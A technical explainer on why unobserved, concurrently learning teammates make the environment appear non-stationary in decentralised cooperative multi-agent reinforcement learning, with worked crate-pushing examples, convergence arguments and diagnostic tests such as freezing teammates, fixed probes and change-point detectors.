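# Non-stationarity from unobserved teammates in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning: diagnosis, remedies and tests

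## How unseen teammates make an agent's environment appear to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment. In the cooperative case, they all work towards a shared reward, and an agent's teammates are all the other agents, whether or not they are still learning.

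When agents learn at the same time and cannot observe one another's actions, an agent may repeat an action in a familiar situation and get, on average, a different result from the one it got earlier in training. This happens because its teammates have changed their behaviour, but to the agent the environment itself appears to have changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it violates the assumption behind most single-agent methods that the environment's dynamics stay fixed.

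Agents learn without information about their teammates for practical reasons. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Context Modeling Problem* (Li, Bao and Gao, 2025) gives the example of industrial robots from different companies, which cannot share their actions because of privacy concerns or limited communication. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) adds settings where the number of agents keeps changing, so a central module designed for a fixed team stops working. A team that keeps learning after its radio link fails also cannot share information. All of these settings call for fully decentralised learning, in which an agent trains and acts without access to its teammates' actions, observations, policies or parameters. The usual alternative, centralised training, lets agents pool information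 while they learn.

### One agent in a fixed world

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state.

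The model assumes the Markov property and stationarity. The Markov property means that the current state contains everything in the history that bears on what happens next. Stationarity means that P and r stay the same throughout. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) treats stationarity as a core assumption. Learning by trial and error relies on it because the agent links an action in a given state to the reward that followed. If that link keeps changing, old experience stops being useful for choosing actions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) makes this point but adds that an agent can still learn in some non-stationary environments, though with more difficulty.

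An agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that had the action values of the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning estimates those best values from experience. After each step the agent adjusts one entry:

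Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as the agent currently estimates it. Q-learning can use experience collected by any policy, including the agent's own much older policies. Implementations with neural networks take advantage of this by storing past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and updating on random samples from it.

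Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a does than the policy's average in state s, and then make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. A single large step can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of this family, guards against that by tracking the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) and maximising the average of

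min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops earning credit once the new policy makes it 1.2 times as likely as the old one did. For an action with a negative advantage, the credit for avoiding it runs out at 0.8 times. The agent therefore has little to gain from moving far in one update.

### Several agents and the joint action

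With N agents in the environment, the next state depends on the joint action (a_1, …, a_N), which lists the actions all agents take at one time step. The transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N), and in a cooperative task every agent receives the same reward r(s, a_1, …, a_N). This is a multi-agent Markov decision process. We write a_-i for the actions of all agents except agent i, and π_-i for their joint policy.

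Often an agent does not see the full state either, and two states that call for different actions may give it the same observation. The usual response to this partial observability is to let the agent act on its history of observations instead of only the latest one. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) reports that this gives better results in experiments. Teammates make the problem harder because, as *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) explains, an agent would in principle have to maintain a joint belief about the state and the other agents' policies before its information was Markovian again.

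Hidden actions are enough to cause non-stationarity, even when agents can observe the state. The derivation below therefore uses the setting of Li and colleagues, where each agent observes the state, its own action and the shared reward, but not its teammates' actions.

### The dynamics one agent experiences

Suppose agent i takes action a_i in state s. At the same moment its teammates choose their actions, and they choose the combination a_-i with probability π_-i(a_-i | s). The environment then draws the next state from P(s′ | s, a_i, a_-i). Agent i records s, a_i and s′, and has no column for a_-i. So the frequency with which it finds s′ after a_i is an average over everything its teammates might have done, with each possibility weighted by how likely they were to do it:

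P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_{a_-i} P(s′ | s, a_i, a_-i) · π_-i(a_-i | s)

The same averaging gives the reward it can expect:

r_i(s, a_i) = Σ_{a_-i} r(s, a_i, a_-i) · π_-i(a_-i | s)

Together these are agent i's induced dynamics, which are the dynamics an independent learner faces. An independent learner is an agent that learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

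On the right-hand side, P and r belong to the joint game and stay fixed throughout training. Someone who recorded every joint action would measure the same transition probabilities at the end of training as at the start. Only π_-i changes when a teammate updates its policy, and P_i and r_i change with it. Agent i's own policy does not appear in the expression. Its learning changes which states it visits, but can alter its induced dynamics only through its teammates' reactions.

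An unseen teammate therefore does not make the environment appear to change as long as its policy is fixed. P_i and r_i are then constant, and agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The teammate's random choices may add to the environment's own randomness, but Q-learning averages over this noise.

Even a teammate that follows a fixed rule breaks the Markov property if the rule uses its memory of earlier steps as well as the current state, because the next state then depends on more than s and a_i. A learning teammate is an extreme case, since its present policy depends on everything it has experienced. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* makes this argument and gives formal conditions under which concurrent learning makes the environment non-Markovian for an independent learner. Adding the teammates' entire learning state to s would make the combined process stationary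 again, but an independent learner sees only part of that process, and that part drifts.

### Two robots and a crate

In a simple example, two robots stand at a crate, and on each trial each robot either pushes or waits. The crate moves with probability 0.9 if both push, and never moves otherwise. The team receives a reward of 1 if the crate moves and loses 0.3 for each push. Each trial is a separate one-step episode, so an action's value is its expected reward.

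The team's expected payoff for each joint action never changes. It is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 per trial if both agents push, −0.3 if only one pushes, and 0 if both wait, so pushing together is the best joint action.

Suppose one robot's partner pushes with probability p. If the robot pushes too, the crate moves with probability 0.9p, and the team loses 0.3 for the robot's push and an average of 0.3p for the partner's. If the robot waits, the crate stays put and the team still loses an average of 0.3p. The partner's penalty is the same either way, so pushing beats waiting by an average of 0.9p − 0.3.

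| Partner's push probability p | Chance that a push moves the crate | Value of pushing | Value of waiting | Pushing minus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 1/3 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.18 | −0.24 | +0.42 |

The robot does better to wait when p is below the break-even point of 1/3, and to push when p is above it. If the partner's p rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, the first robot's best action changes from waiting to pushing, although the crate's weight and the floor's roughness stay the same. The value of waiting also falls, from −0.06 to −0.24. If the partner's p were 0.8 from the start and stayed there, results would still vary between trials, but the averages would settle at +0.18 for pushing and −0.24 for waiting, and the robot would learn to push.

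A robot could infer its partner's action here from the reward, because one robot pushing alone lowers the team's reward by 0.3 and both pushing lowers it by 0.6. An independent learner only averages the rewards it receives. The inference would also fail if the penalties were noisier or the team were larger.

### Where the convergence proof breaks

For a single agent, Q-learning comes with a guarantee. If the states and actions are finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (their sum is infinite, the sum of their squares finite), the estimates converge with probability one to the optimal action values, here Q_opt. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, prove this from two facts about an operation that they take from dynamic programming, value iteration. In terms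 of rewards, it replaces a table of values Q by

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The first fact is that the target in Q-learning is an unbiased estimate of TQ. Any one sample may be off, but on average the agent is carrying out T. The second is that T is a contraction: when γ is below 1 and T acts on two different tables, the largest gap between them shrinks by at least the factor γ. Since Q_opt is the one table that T leaves unchanged, the expected update always pulls towards it:

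‖TQ_t − Q_opt‖ ≤ γ · ‖Q_t − Q_opt‖

where ‖·‖ stands for the largest gap in the table. The shrinking learning rates take care of the remaining noise.

For an independent learner among learning teammates, P_i and r_i take the place of P and r, and they carry a date. So does the operation, which becomes T_t. Much of the argument survives this. A fresh sample is still an unbiased estimate of T_t Q (a sample from an old replay buffer is not, since it reflects policies the teammates have given up), and each T_t is still a contraction. The casualty is the common destination. Each T_t pulls towards its own fixed table, and no single Q_opt serves them all. With any candidate table Q_c in its place, the inequality becomes

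‖T_t Q_t − Q_c‖ ≤ γ · ‖Q_t − Q_c‖ + ‖T_t Q_c − Q_c‖

The new term on the right measures how wrong Q_c is for the teammates' current policies. Better estimates by the agent do not reduce this term, and it need not go to zero while the teammates keep changing their policies. The proof therefore cannot show convergence, which is why Jiang and colleagues state that independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee.

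The shrinking learning rate helps in a fixed world but slows adaptation when a teammate changes. Suppose a robot at the crate sets α to one over the number of times it has tried an action, so that each estimate is the plain average of all results so far. It has tried both actions 1,000 times with a partner that pushed with probability 0.2. The partner then switches to 0.8. The robot's averages now mix the two periods, and pushing will not look better than waiting until the average p in its records passes 1/3. That takes about 286 further tries of each action. Since the robot's estimates still favour waiting, it will push only when it explores, so those 286 pushes may take a long time.

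Part of the guarantee still holds if the teammates' behaviour becomes steadier. In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) prove a relaxed convergence theorem for environments whose transition and cost functions keep changing, provided the changes stay bounded in the limit. They apply it to Q-learning and other methods. They also show that the optimal values are Lipschitz continuous in these functions, so a small change in the dynamics can shift the values only by a proportionately small amount. Even a small shift can change the best action, however. At the crate, a partner's drift from p = 0.32 to p = 0.35 moves the difference in value between pushing and waiting by only 0.027, but this takes it from −0.012 to +0.015 and so reverses which action is better.

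### When everyone adapts at once

So far, the partner's changes have not depended on what the learning robot does. When every agent in a team is learning, each agent's update alters the induced dynamics of the others, and their responses alter its own dynamics in turn. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem, in which the best policy changes as the other agents' policies change.

Suppose robot A pushes the crate with probability 0.8 and robot B with probability 0.2, and both learn for a while before either changes its policy. A finds that pushing is worth 0.12 less than waiting, while B finds that it is worth 0.42 more. When both act on what they have learned, A's probability of pushing drops to 0.2 and B's rises to 0.8. The next round of updates swaps them back. In either arrangement, the team's expected return is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.156 per trial, which is worse than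 if both robots had waited. Both robots' estimates were correct, but each responded to a policy that its partner was about to change.

The outcome depends on the size of the steps. If both robots had followed the same estimates in very small, equal steps, B's push probability would have passed one third while A's was still near 0.67. From then on, each robot would have pushed often enough to make the other push more, until both pushed every time.

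Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate the cycle with repeated rock-paper-scissors, where each player learns to beat the other's favourite move, which gives the other a reason to switch. No pair of fixed moves in that game would leave both players with no reason to switch. A cooperative task always has at least one such combination, the best joint action, so the agents can stop switching if they reach it. Policy-gradient learners face the same difficulty as Q-learners, because each estimates its advantages under teammate policies that are still changing.

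### The first studies of independent learners

The comparison between agents that ignore one another and agents that do not goes back to Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Tan trained simulated hunters with Q-learning to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. When one hunter could make a catch alone, sharing policies or experience sped up learning, but independent hunters eventually performed as well. When a catch required two hunters at or next to the prey, independent hunters tended to head straight for a prey each. They succeeded if they happened to choose the same one and received a penalty if they did not, and with further training their performance fluctuated without improving. Hunters that could also sense their partner's position started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but then overtook the independent ones.

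Tan argued that independent hunters failed because they "ignore each other" and cannot tell a nearby partner from a distant one. This explanation concerns partial observability as much as non-stationarity. The better hunters gained a missing piece of the state, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that information from the effect of the partner's changing policy.

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied games with no state, in which two agents repeatedly choose an action each and receive a common reward. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe their partner's actions, keep a value for every joint action, and use past frequencies to estimate how often the partner chooses each action. They noted that an agent learning beside other learners is in a non-stationary environment,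 so its Q-values are not guaranteed to converge, but that the method can still succeed if each agent's strategy eventually settles.

In these games it does settle. Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one, where an equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. This requires that the learning rates shrink in the usual way, that every agent keeps trying all its actions, and that exploration gradually dies out, so that the agents increasingly play the actions they estimate to be best. They warn that convergence may take very long in complicated games, because exploration and learning rates have both dwindled by the time an agent needs to switch actions. The equilibrium also need not be a good one. At the crate, both robots waiting is an equilibrium too, since a robot that starts pushing alone lowers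 the team's payoff by 0.3.

Joint-action learners gained surprisingly little from seeing their partner's actions. In a game that gave a reward of 10 if the two agents' actions matched and 0 otherwise, they coordinated only somewhat faster than independent learners. This is because a joint-action learner chooses an action by averaging its joint values over its beliefs about the partner, which is the same averaging that produces the induced dynamics. Its advantage is that its joint values stay valid when the partner changes. A robot that knew the crate's three outcomes of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 would only have to re-estimate p. But beliefs based on a long record change slowly, and Claus and Boutilier found in early trials that it helped to base them on a recent window of play.

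They also describe games in which a heavy penalty for mismatched actions drives both kinds of learner to a safe but mediocre equilibrium. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent rejects the better action because it judges that action by its average result over its teammates' poor choices. Li and colleagues treat this as a second consequence of hidden actions, distinct from non-stationarity. It can trap an agent even when its teammates' behaviour has stopped changing.

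How much non-stationarity hurts in a given task has to be measured. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent with centralised Q-learning in a predator–prey grid world, varying the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse than independent learning, even though the agents saw the whole state and kept exact tables of values. A small grid world is weak evidence about large neural networks, but the independent learners did well there without any guarantee of convergence.

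## Checking whether changing teammates are the cause of unstable learning

An independent learner cannot tell why an action starts to give different results. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that a teammate may have changed its policy or taken an exploratory action, or the environment may be random. Partial observability and an unstable optimiser can also make learning erratic. People also easily mistake relative overgeneralisation for non-stationarity, although its symptom is a stable but poor result. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

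The most informative checks require a simulator or laboratory where the experimenter controls every agent, but weaker checks can be done using only one agent's records.

### Freezing the teammates

The most direct check is to train two copies of the team from a saved checkpoint at which learning is unstable. In the first copy, all agents continue learning. In the second, only the agent under study learns, while its teammates keep their policies and exploration rates from the checkpoint. In both copies, the agent under study uses the same learning rate and exploration schedule and starts with an empty replay buffer, because old transitions would reflect its teammates' earlier policies. The check requires several checkpoints and random seeds, because a single run may stabilise by chance.

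If changing teammates cause the instability, the agent's value estimates will settle in the copy with frozen teammates and keep changing in the other. In the crate example, a robot should learn to wait if its partner stays at p = 0.2 and to push if its partner stays at p = 0.8.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, ran a small experiment that works as a freeze test. An agent walks down a corridor with two routes to the goal. The top route opens only while a partner holds a switch and a rock is intact, and the bottom route opens only once the partner has cleared the rock. When two Q-learners trained together for 8,000 episodes, their preferred route changed about 126 times on average over ten seeds. When the partner always held the switch, the steps common to the agent's successful runs matched the true common steps at all 240 checks in each of three seeds. This contrast somewhat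 overstates the effect of freezing the partner, because a partner that never clears the rock also keeps the bottom route closed, leaving the agent only one route. Freezing the partner at a policy that sometimes clears the rock would be a stricter test.

The frozen copy also helps to recognise the other causes.

If environment noise is the cause, individual rewards keep varying after teammates' policies are frozen, but their averages settle. Matignon and colleagues describe a game in which one joint action pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. If both agents keep choosing that joint action, each continues to receive both rewards while its running average approaches 7. Teammates' exploration adds the same kind of noise. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1, that is 19% of steps with two agents and 52%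 with seven. Repeating the frozen run with teammates' exploration turned off shows how much of the noise it causes.

A stable run with frozen teammates does not rule out partial observability, because an agent that confuses two states may settle on an average of their values. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) offers a test that needs no access to the hidden state. It uses TD(λ), a family of methods for estimating action values. With λ = 0 the estimate relies on the predicted value of the next observation, and with λ = 1 it relies on the rewards that followed. For a fixed policy, the two estimates agree if the agent observes the full state, and a gap between them indicates that its observations leave something out. A few policies produce no gap even under partial observability, but small random changes to such a policy will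 almost surely reveal one. The test should be run with teammates frozen, so that the values are not also drifting. A frozen teammate that acts on its memory of earlier steps can also produce a gap.

Neural networks can keep changing an agent's choices even when nothing around it changes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in single agents playing Atari games. After one update, the highest-valued action had changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN agents and about 6% for R2D2 agents. In a survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median guess was that a change in 10% of states would take 1,000 updates. The churn continued after performance had levelled off, and it also occurred in training on data from a fixed distribution. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn in the value estimates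 and churn in the policy reinforce each other. In the freeze test, average return is therefore a better sign of trouble in a network learner than changing actions. If the return stays unstable in the frozen copy, the experimenter can train the agent on a fixed set of recorded transitions. Instability that persists there cannot come from teammates.

**Relative overgeneralisation.** Here learning settles in both copies, on an inferior action. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example with these shared rewards:

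| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent plays c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play a. But against a partner that chooses at random, a yields an average reward of 3.3, b 3.7 and c 4.3, so both agents drift towards c. Freezing the partner at its current policy does not remove this problem. Replacing it with a scripted partner that always plays a is a better test. If the agent then learns a easily, its learning method works and the problem came from averaging over the partner's actions, which is called overgeneralisation. Distinguishing this from noise matters because learners that give less weight to bad outcomes avoid overgeneralisation but can be misled by lucky rewards, as *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

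If learning stabilises when the teammates are frozen, their changes were necessary for the instability, though perhaps not sufficient. A fragile optimiser may have amplified changes that a more robust one would have tolerated. Identifying the teammate responsible requires further runs that freeze one teammate at a time. If learning remains unstable after the freeze, some other cause is sufficient to produce the instability, but the teammates' changes may still have made it worse.

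### Holding the agent fixed instead

The reverse experiment fixes a copy of the agent's policy, called a probe, and runs it with successive checkpoints of the learning teammates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change as its teammates learn, even if its own policy and the environment stay the same. In the crate example, a probe that always pushes would earn −0.18 per trial with the partner at p = 0.2 and +0.18 with the partner at p = 0.8.

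If the probe's return changes, the agent's own optimiser is not the cause, because it plays no part in the probe. The environment itself may still have changed, for example if a floor grew slippery, which Maisonhaute and colleagues distinguish from the non-stationarity that learning agents cause. Running the same probe with frozen teammates over the same period distinguishes the two causes, since the return should stay flat if only the teammates were changing. A steady return with learning teammates is weaker evidence, because they may have changed in ways that cancel out or that matter only to other policies.

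A finer check, also using the probe's data, compares a dynamics model's error on old and fresh experience. The experimenter fits a model to data from one period, so that it predicts the next state and reward from the current state and the agent's own action, and then tests it on data from a later period. A model fitted to pushes at p = 0.2 predicts that the crate moves with probability 0.18. Its mean squared error is 0.148 on more data from that period and 0.493 after the partner switches to 0.8.

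Only part of that rise comes from the model being out of date. A model refitted to the new data would still have an error of 0.202, because an outcome with probability 0.72 is harder to predict than one with probability 0.18. A fair test therefore compares the old model with a refitted one on the same fresh data. Pure noise and partial observability both make the two errors large but equal. If partial observability is the cause, the errors fall when the model also receives the history of observations.

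The probe is essential because a learning agent visits new states, where an old model does badly even if the dynamics have not changed. Under partial observability, an agent that changes its own behaviour can also change which hidden states produce a given observation.

Logs pooled over a whole training run can also show influence between agents that never interacted. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested pairs of agents taken from separate runs. They used transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's past actions help to predict another's next action beyond what the other's own past reveals. They judged significance against shuffled data, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With data pooled over all of training, the test gave a false alarm for 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the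 other. The agents had all reduced their exploration over time, and having a trend in both agents' actions was enough to produce the false alarms.

Dropping the early part of training lowered the rate to 3.05% in the first game but only to 11.8% in the second. Shuffling one agent's actions only within blocks of training time lowered it to 5.25% and 5.50%. Neither remedy lowered it to 5% in a version of the first game with four learners. Someone who sees one robot's push rate rise while another's results change should therefore compare the two within short stretches of training before inferring that one caused the other.

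### Measuring how far the teammates move

If the test bench gives access to the teammates' policies, the experimenter can measure their movement directly. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over actions, of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(π, π′) = ½ · Σ_a | π(a | s) − π′(a | s) |

It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. A partner whose p changes from 0.2 to 0.8 has moved by 0.6.

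Malenfant shows that the probability of any outcome of an agent's action can change by at most the distance its teammates' joint policy has moved in that state, and that the expected reward can change by at most twice the largest reward times that distance. At the crate, the chance that a push succeeds rises by 0.54, just inside the limit of 0.6. The largest expected reward is 0.3 in absolute value, so the reward limit is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the value of pushing changes by exactly that amount.

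If teammates' policies have not changed, they cannot be the cause of unstable learning, but even a large change does not prove that they are. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines non-stationarity by the largest divergence between teammates' successive joint policies. It also gives an example with three agents in which the third agent's policy could change completely without altering the other two agents' transitions, because its actions do not affect them. Measurements of policy change are most useful when compared with a probe's return to see whether the two change together.

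Judging by the churn figures from Atari, a teammate that learns with the same kind of network may change its preferred action in several per cent of states at every update, even after the team's return has levelled off. These changes come from instability in the teammate's optimiser, but they make the environment non-stationary for the other agents.

The table brings the checks together. Its third column assumes data from a fixed probe.

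| Cause | With teammates frozen | Old model against refitted model on fresh data | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing teammates | Averages settle, but not in the copy where all learn | Old model is worse | A probe's return drifts only while teammates learn |
| Environment noise | Rewards vary, averages settle | Equally large errors | More samples steady the averages in both copies |
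| Partial observability | May settle on a blend of different states | Equally large errors, smaller with history | Value estimates differ with λ |
| Relative overgeneralisation | Settles on an inferior action, as before | Equal errors | The agent learns the better action with a scripted partner |
| Optimiser instability | Keeps moving | Equal errors | Keeps moving on a fixed data set |

Several causes often operate at once, in which case the results will be mixed. The rows describe pure cases.

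### Detecting a change from one agent's records

Outside a test bench, nobody may be able to freeze the teammates or read their policies. An agent can still watch its own results for a change. At the crate, 20 pushes should move the crate about 3.6 times if the partner pushes with probability 0.2, and about 14.4 times if it pushes with probability 0.8. Suppose the robot divides its pushes into successive windows and raises an alarm whenever the crate moves in at least half the pushes of a window. The binomial distribution gives the cost of each window length:

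| Pushes per window | False alarms per 1,000 pushes at p = 0.2 | Chance that the first full window at p = 0.8 raises an alarm | Average delay in pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 86% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 97% | 10.4 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 99% | 20.2 |

The delays assume that the partner changes just as a window begins. Lengthening the window from 5 pushes to 20 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer but the delay three to four times longer. Windows are measured in pushes rather than trials, so a robot that currently prefers to wait, and pushes on one trial in twenty to explore, needs 400 trials to fill the longest window.

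Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the partner goes from 0.2 to 0.4, pushing becomes the better action, but 20 pushes then move the crate only 7.2 times on average. Each window has a 14% chance of raising an alarm, so the average delay is about 140 pushes. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Whatever the threshold, the robot could not tell from an alarm whether its partner or the floor had changed.

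An agent with a list of candidate teammate types can check for changes more specifically. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes a detector that estimates how likely each type is over time, arranges those estimates like an image, and passes them to a neural network trained to detect switches between types. The detector helps most when a teammate switches to a type that the agent had almost ruled out.

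Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a detector that needs only the team's return after each episode. Their method, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), averages the last eight returns and computes a running variance that jumps when this average changes abruptly. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ten latest variance values with earlier ones from a window of 25. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With their settings, it must exceed 0.92 out of 1 to detect a change, so the recent values must hardly overlap with the earlier ones.

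The task had a speaker, which saw the colour of the goal, and a listener, which had to move to the landmark of that colour. The two trained for 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule that determined which landmark earned a reward. They compared PPR with the same statistical test applied to smoothed returns and to raw returns, in three runs per scenario.

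| Detector | Delay after reward change (episodes) | Alarms before it | Delay after colour change (episodes) | Alarms before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 262 | 8.3 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 |

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva interpret this as a trade-off between speed and stability, but the smoothed-return detector may not have detected anything. It raised about 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. Random alarms at that rate would also follow the change after about 67 episodes on average, and the measured delays of 104 and 52 fall on either side of that. PPR's delay of about 250 episodes does reflect a real response, because random alarms at its rate would take roughly 1,900 to 2,400 episodes.

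However, PPR was sensitive to its settings. Averaging over five or ten returns instead of eight raised the delay after the colour change to 674 and 1,100 episodes respectively, and removing the memory from the variance made PPR miss the change in all three runs. These comparisons used the same three seeds as the main colour-change result, so the chosen setting probably looks better than it would on new seeds.

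The study also doesn't show how well PPR detects changing teammates, because the researchers changed the task rather than an agent's policy. Alarms before the task change count as false, but some may have been caused by real shifts in the speaker's and listener's behaviour, since both were learning throughout.

### How long old experience stays valid

If teammates are changing, the next question is how quickly an agent's knowledge goes out of date. Malenfant treats the agent's situation as a sequence of Markov decision processes, one per episode, each with the dynamics induced by the teammates' policies in that episode. Malenfant assumes that teammates choose their actions from the current state and change their policies only between episodes.

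Suppose an episode has at most H − 1 transitions, where H counts the steps including the final one. The drift budget after E updates by one teammate is

drift = (H − 1) · Σ_e max_s TV( π_e(· | s), π_{e−1}(· | s) )

with the sum running over the updates e = 1, …, E. It adds up the largest movement in any state at each update and multiplies the total by the number of transitions, because each transition gives the old and new processes another chance to diverge. The result is an upper limit on how much the probability of any kind of episode can have changed for a fixed probe.

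Agents often try to reuse what their successful episodes had in common, such as going through a particular door. Malenfant calls the share of successes that contain such a pattern its coverage. If a fraction p_0 of episodes succeeded at the start, coverage can fall by as much as drift / p_0. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 episodes succeed, and teammates' changes turn 10 successes that used the door into successes that did not. The drift is 1% of all episodes, but coverage falls by 5 percentage points because those 10 episodes are 5% of the successes. A small drift can therefore distort what an agent has learned from its successes more when success is rarer.

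This gives a minimum lifetime. If coverage can fall by a margin m before the pattern stops being useful, and each update moves the teammate's policy by at most d in any state, the pattern is safe for at least

m · p_0 / ( d · (H − 1) )

updates, rounded down. For smooth policies with bounded updates, d is proportional to the teammate's learning rate, so halving that rate doubles the guaranteed lifetime.

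Suppose two robots have up to 11 moves to deliver the crate in a longer version of the task. They succeed in half the episodes, and 95% of the successes go through the left door. The first robot relies on the left door as long as at least 80% of successes use it, so m = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. If its partner's policy changes by at most 0.001 per update, the guarantee lasts 0.15 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 11) = 6.8 updates, or six full ones. Halving the partner's learning rate extends it to 13. At the original learning rate, if only one episode in ten succeeded, the guarantee would last one update.

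The guarantee is short because it assumes that every movement in every state works against the pattern. In practice the pattern may last far longer, or for ever if the partner stops changing. The formula also uses the largest movement in any state, so it is useless for teammates that always take the highest-valued action. When such a teammate changes its choice in even one state, d equals 1. With the churn that Schaul and colleagues measured, that would happen at practically every update.

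In the corridor, the lifetime closely followed the predicted rate. Malenfant started a policy-gradient partner holding the switch and let it learn to clear the rock. The top route's coverage fell below the threshold after an average of 127.9 updates at a step size of 0.25, and 9.6 at a step size of 4. Across five step sizes, a linear function of 1/step size explained more than 99.99% of the variation in lifetime. This confirms the mathematics in a task simple enough to solve exactly, with a partner that steadily moved in the harmful direction.

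In another corridor experiment, the partner held the switch less and less reliably. Every success still used the top route, so coverage stayed at 100%, but the success rate of a fixed plan for taking that route fell from 100% to 10%. An agent should therefore monitor its success rate as well as coverage.

Malenfant also tested whether falling coverage gives early warning of failure, in two studies with 64 independent runs each and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The first had a single controller whose actuator gradually weakened and recovered. Warnings based on coverage scored 0.592 in average precision, where 1 means every real warning ranks above every false one, against 0.355 for warnings based on the slope of the return. Using the coverage signal to decide when to switch to a backup controller gave a mean reward of 0.9944, almost the same as switching with perfect knowledge of the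 actuator. The coverage monitor was also given most of the controller's physics, which the return monitor was not, so the gap between them can't be attributed to coverage alone.

The second study used an image classifier that periodically learned misleading shortcuts, and the advantage was much smaller, 0.384 against 0.345. Both studies support monitoring what successes have in common, but neither had any teammates, and in both the drift came from outside.

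A third experiment used learning teammates in a version of Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents must cooperate to collect food. Malenfant's preregistered measure, the current shortfall in coverage, predicted failures with an old partner policy less well than the slope of the return did (0.526 against 0.743). Malenfant then switched to the drop in coverage over the last three checkpoints, which scored 0.971 and beat the slope in all eight pairings. Malenfant chose this measure after seeing those same eight pairings, so the result is a hypothesis that needs testing on new ones.

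## Deciding whether agents may share information during training

If teammates' changing behaviour makes learning unstable, the most direct remedy is to show each agent what the others did during training. Whether this is possible depends on where the agents will learn and work, so this question comes before the choice of algorithm.

Fully decentralised learning asks the least of the setting, because agents exchange nothing. Something must still deliver the team's reward to each of them.

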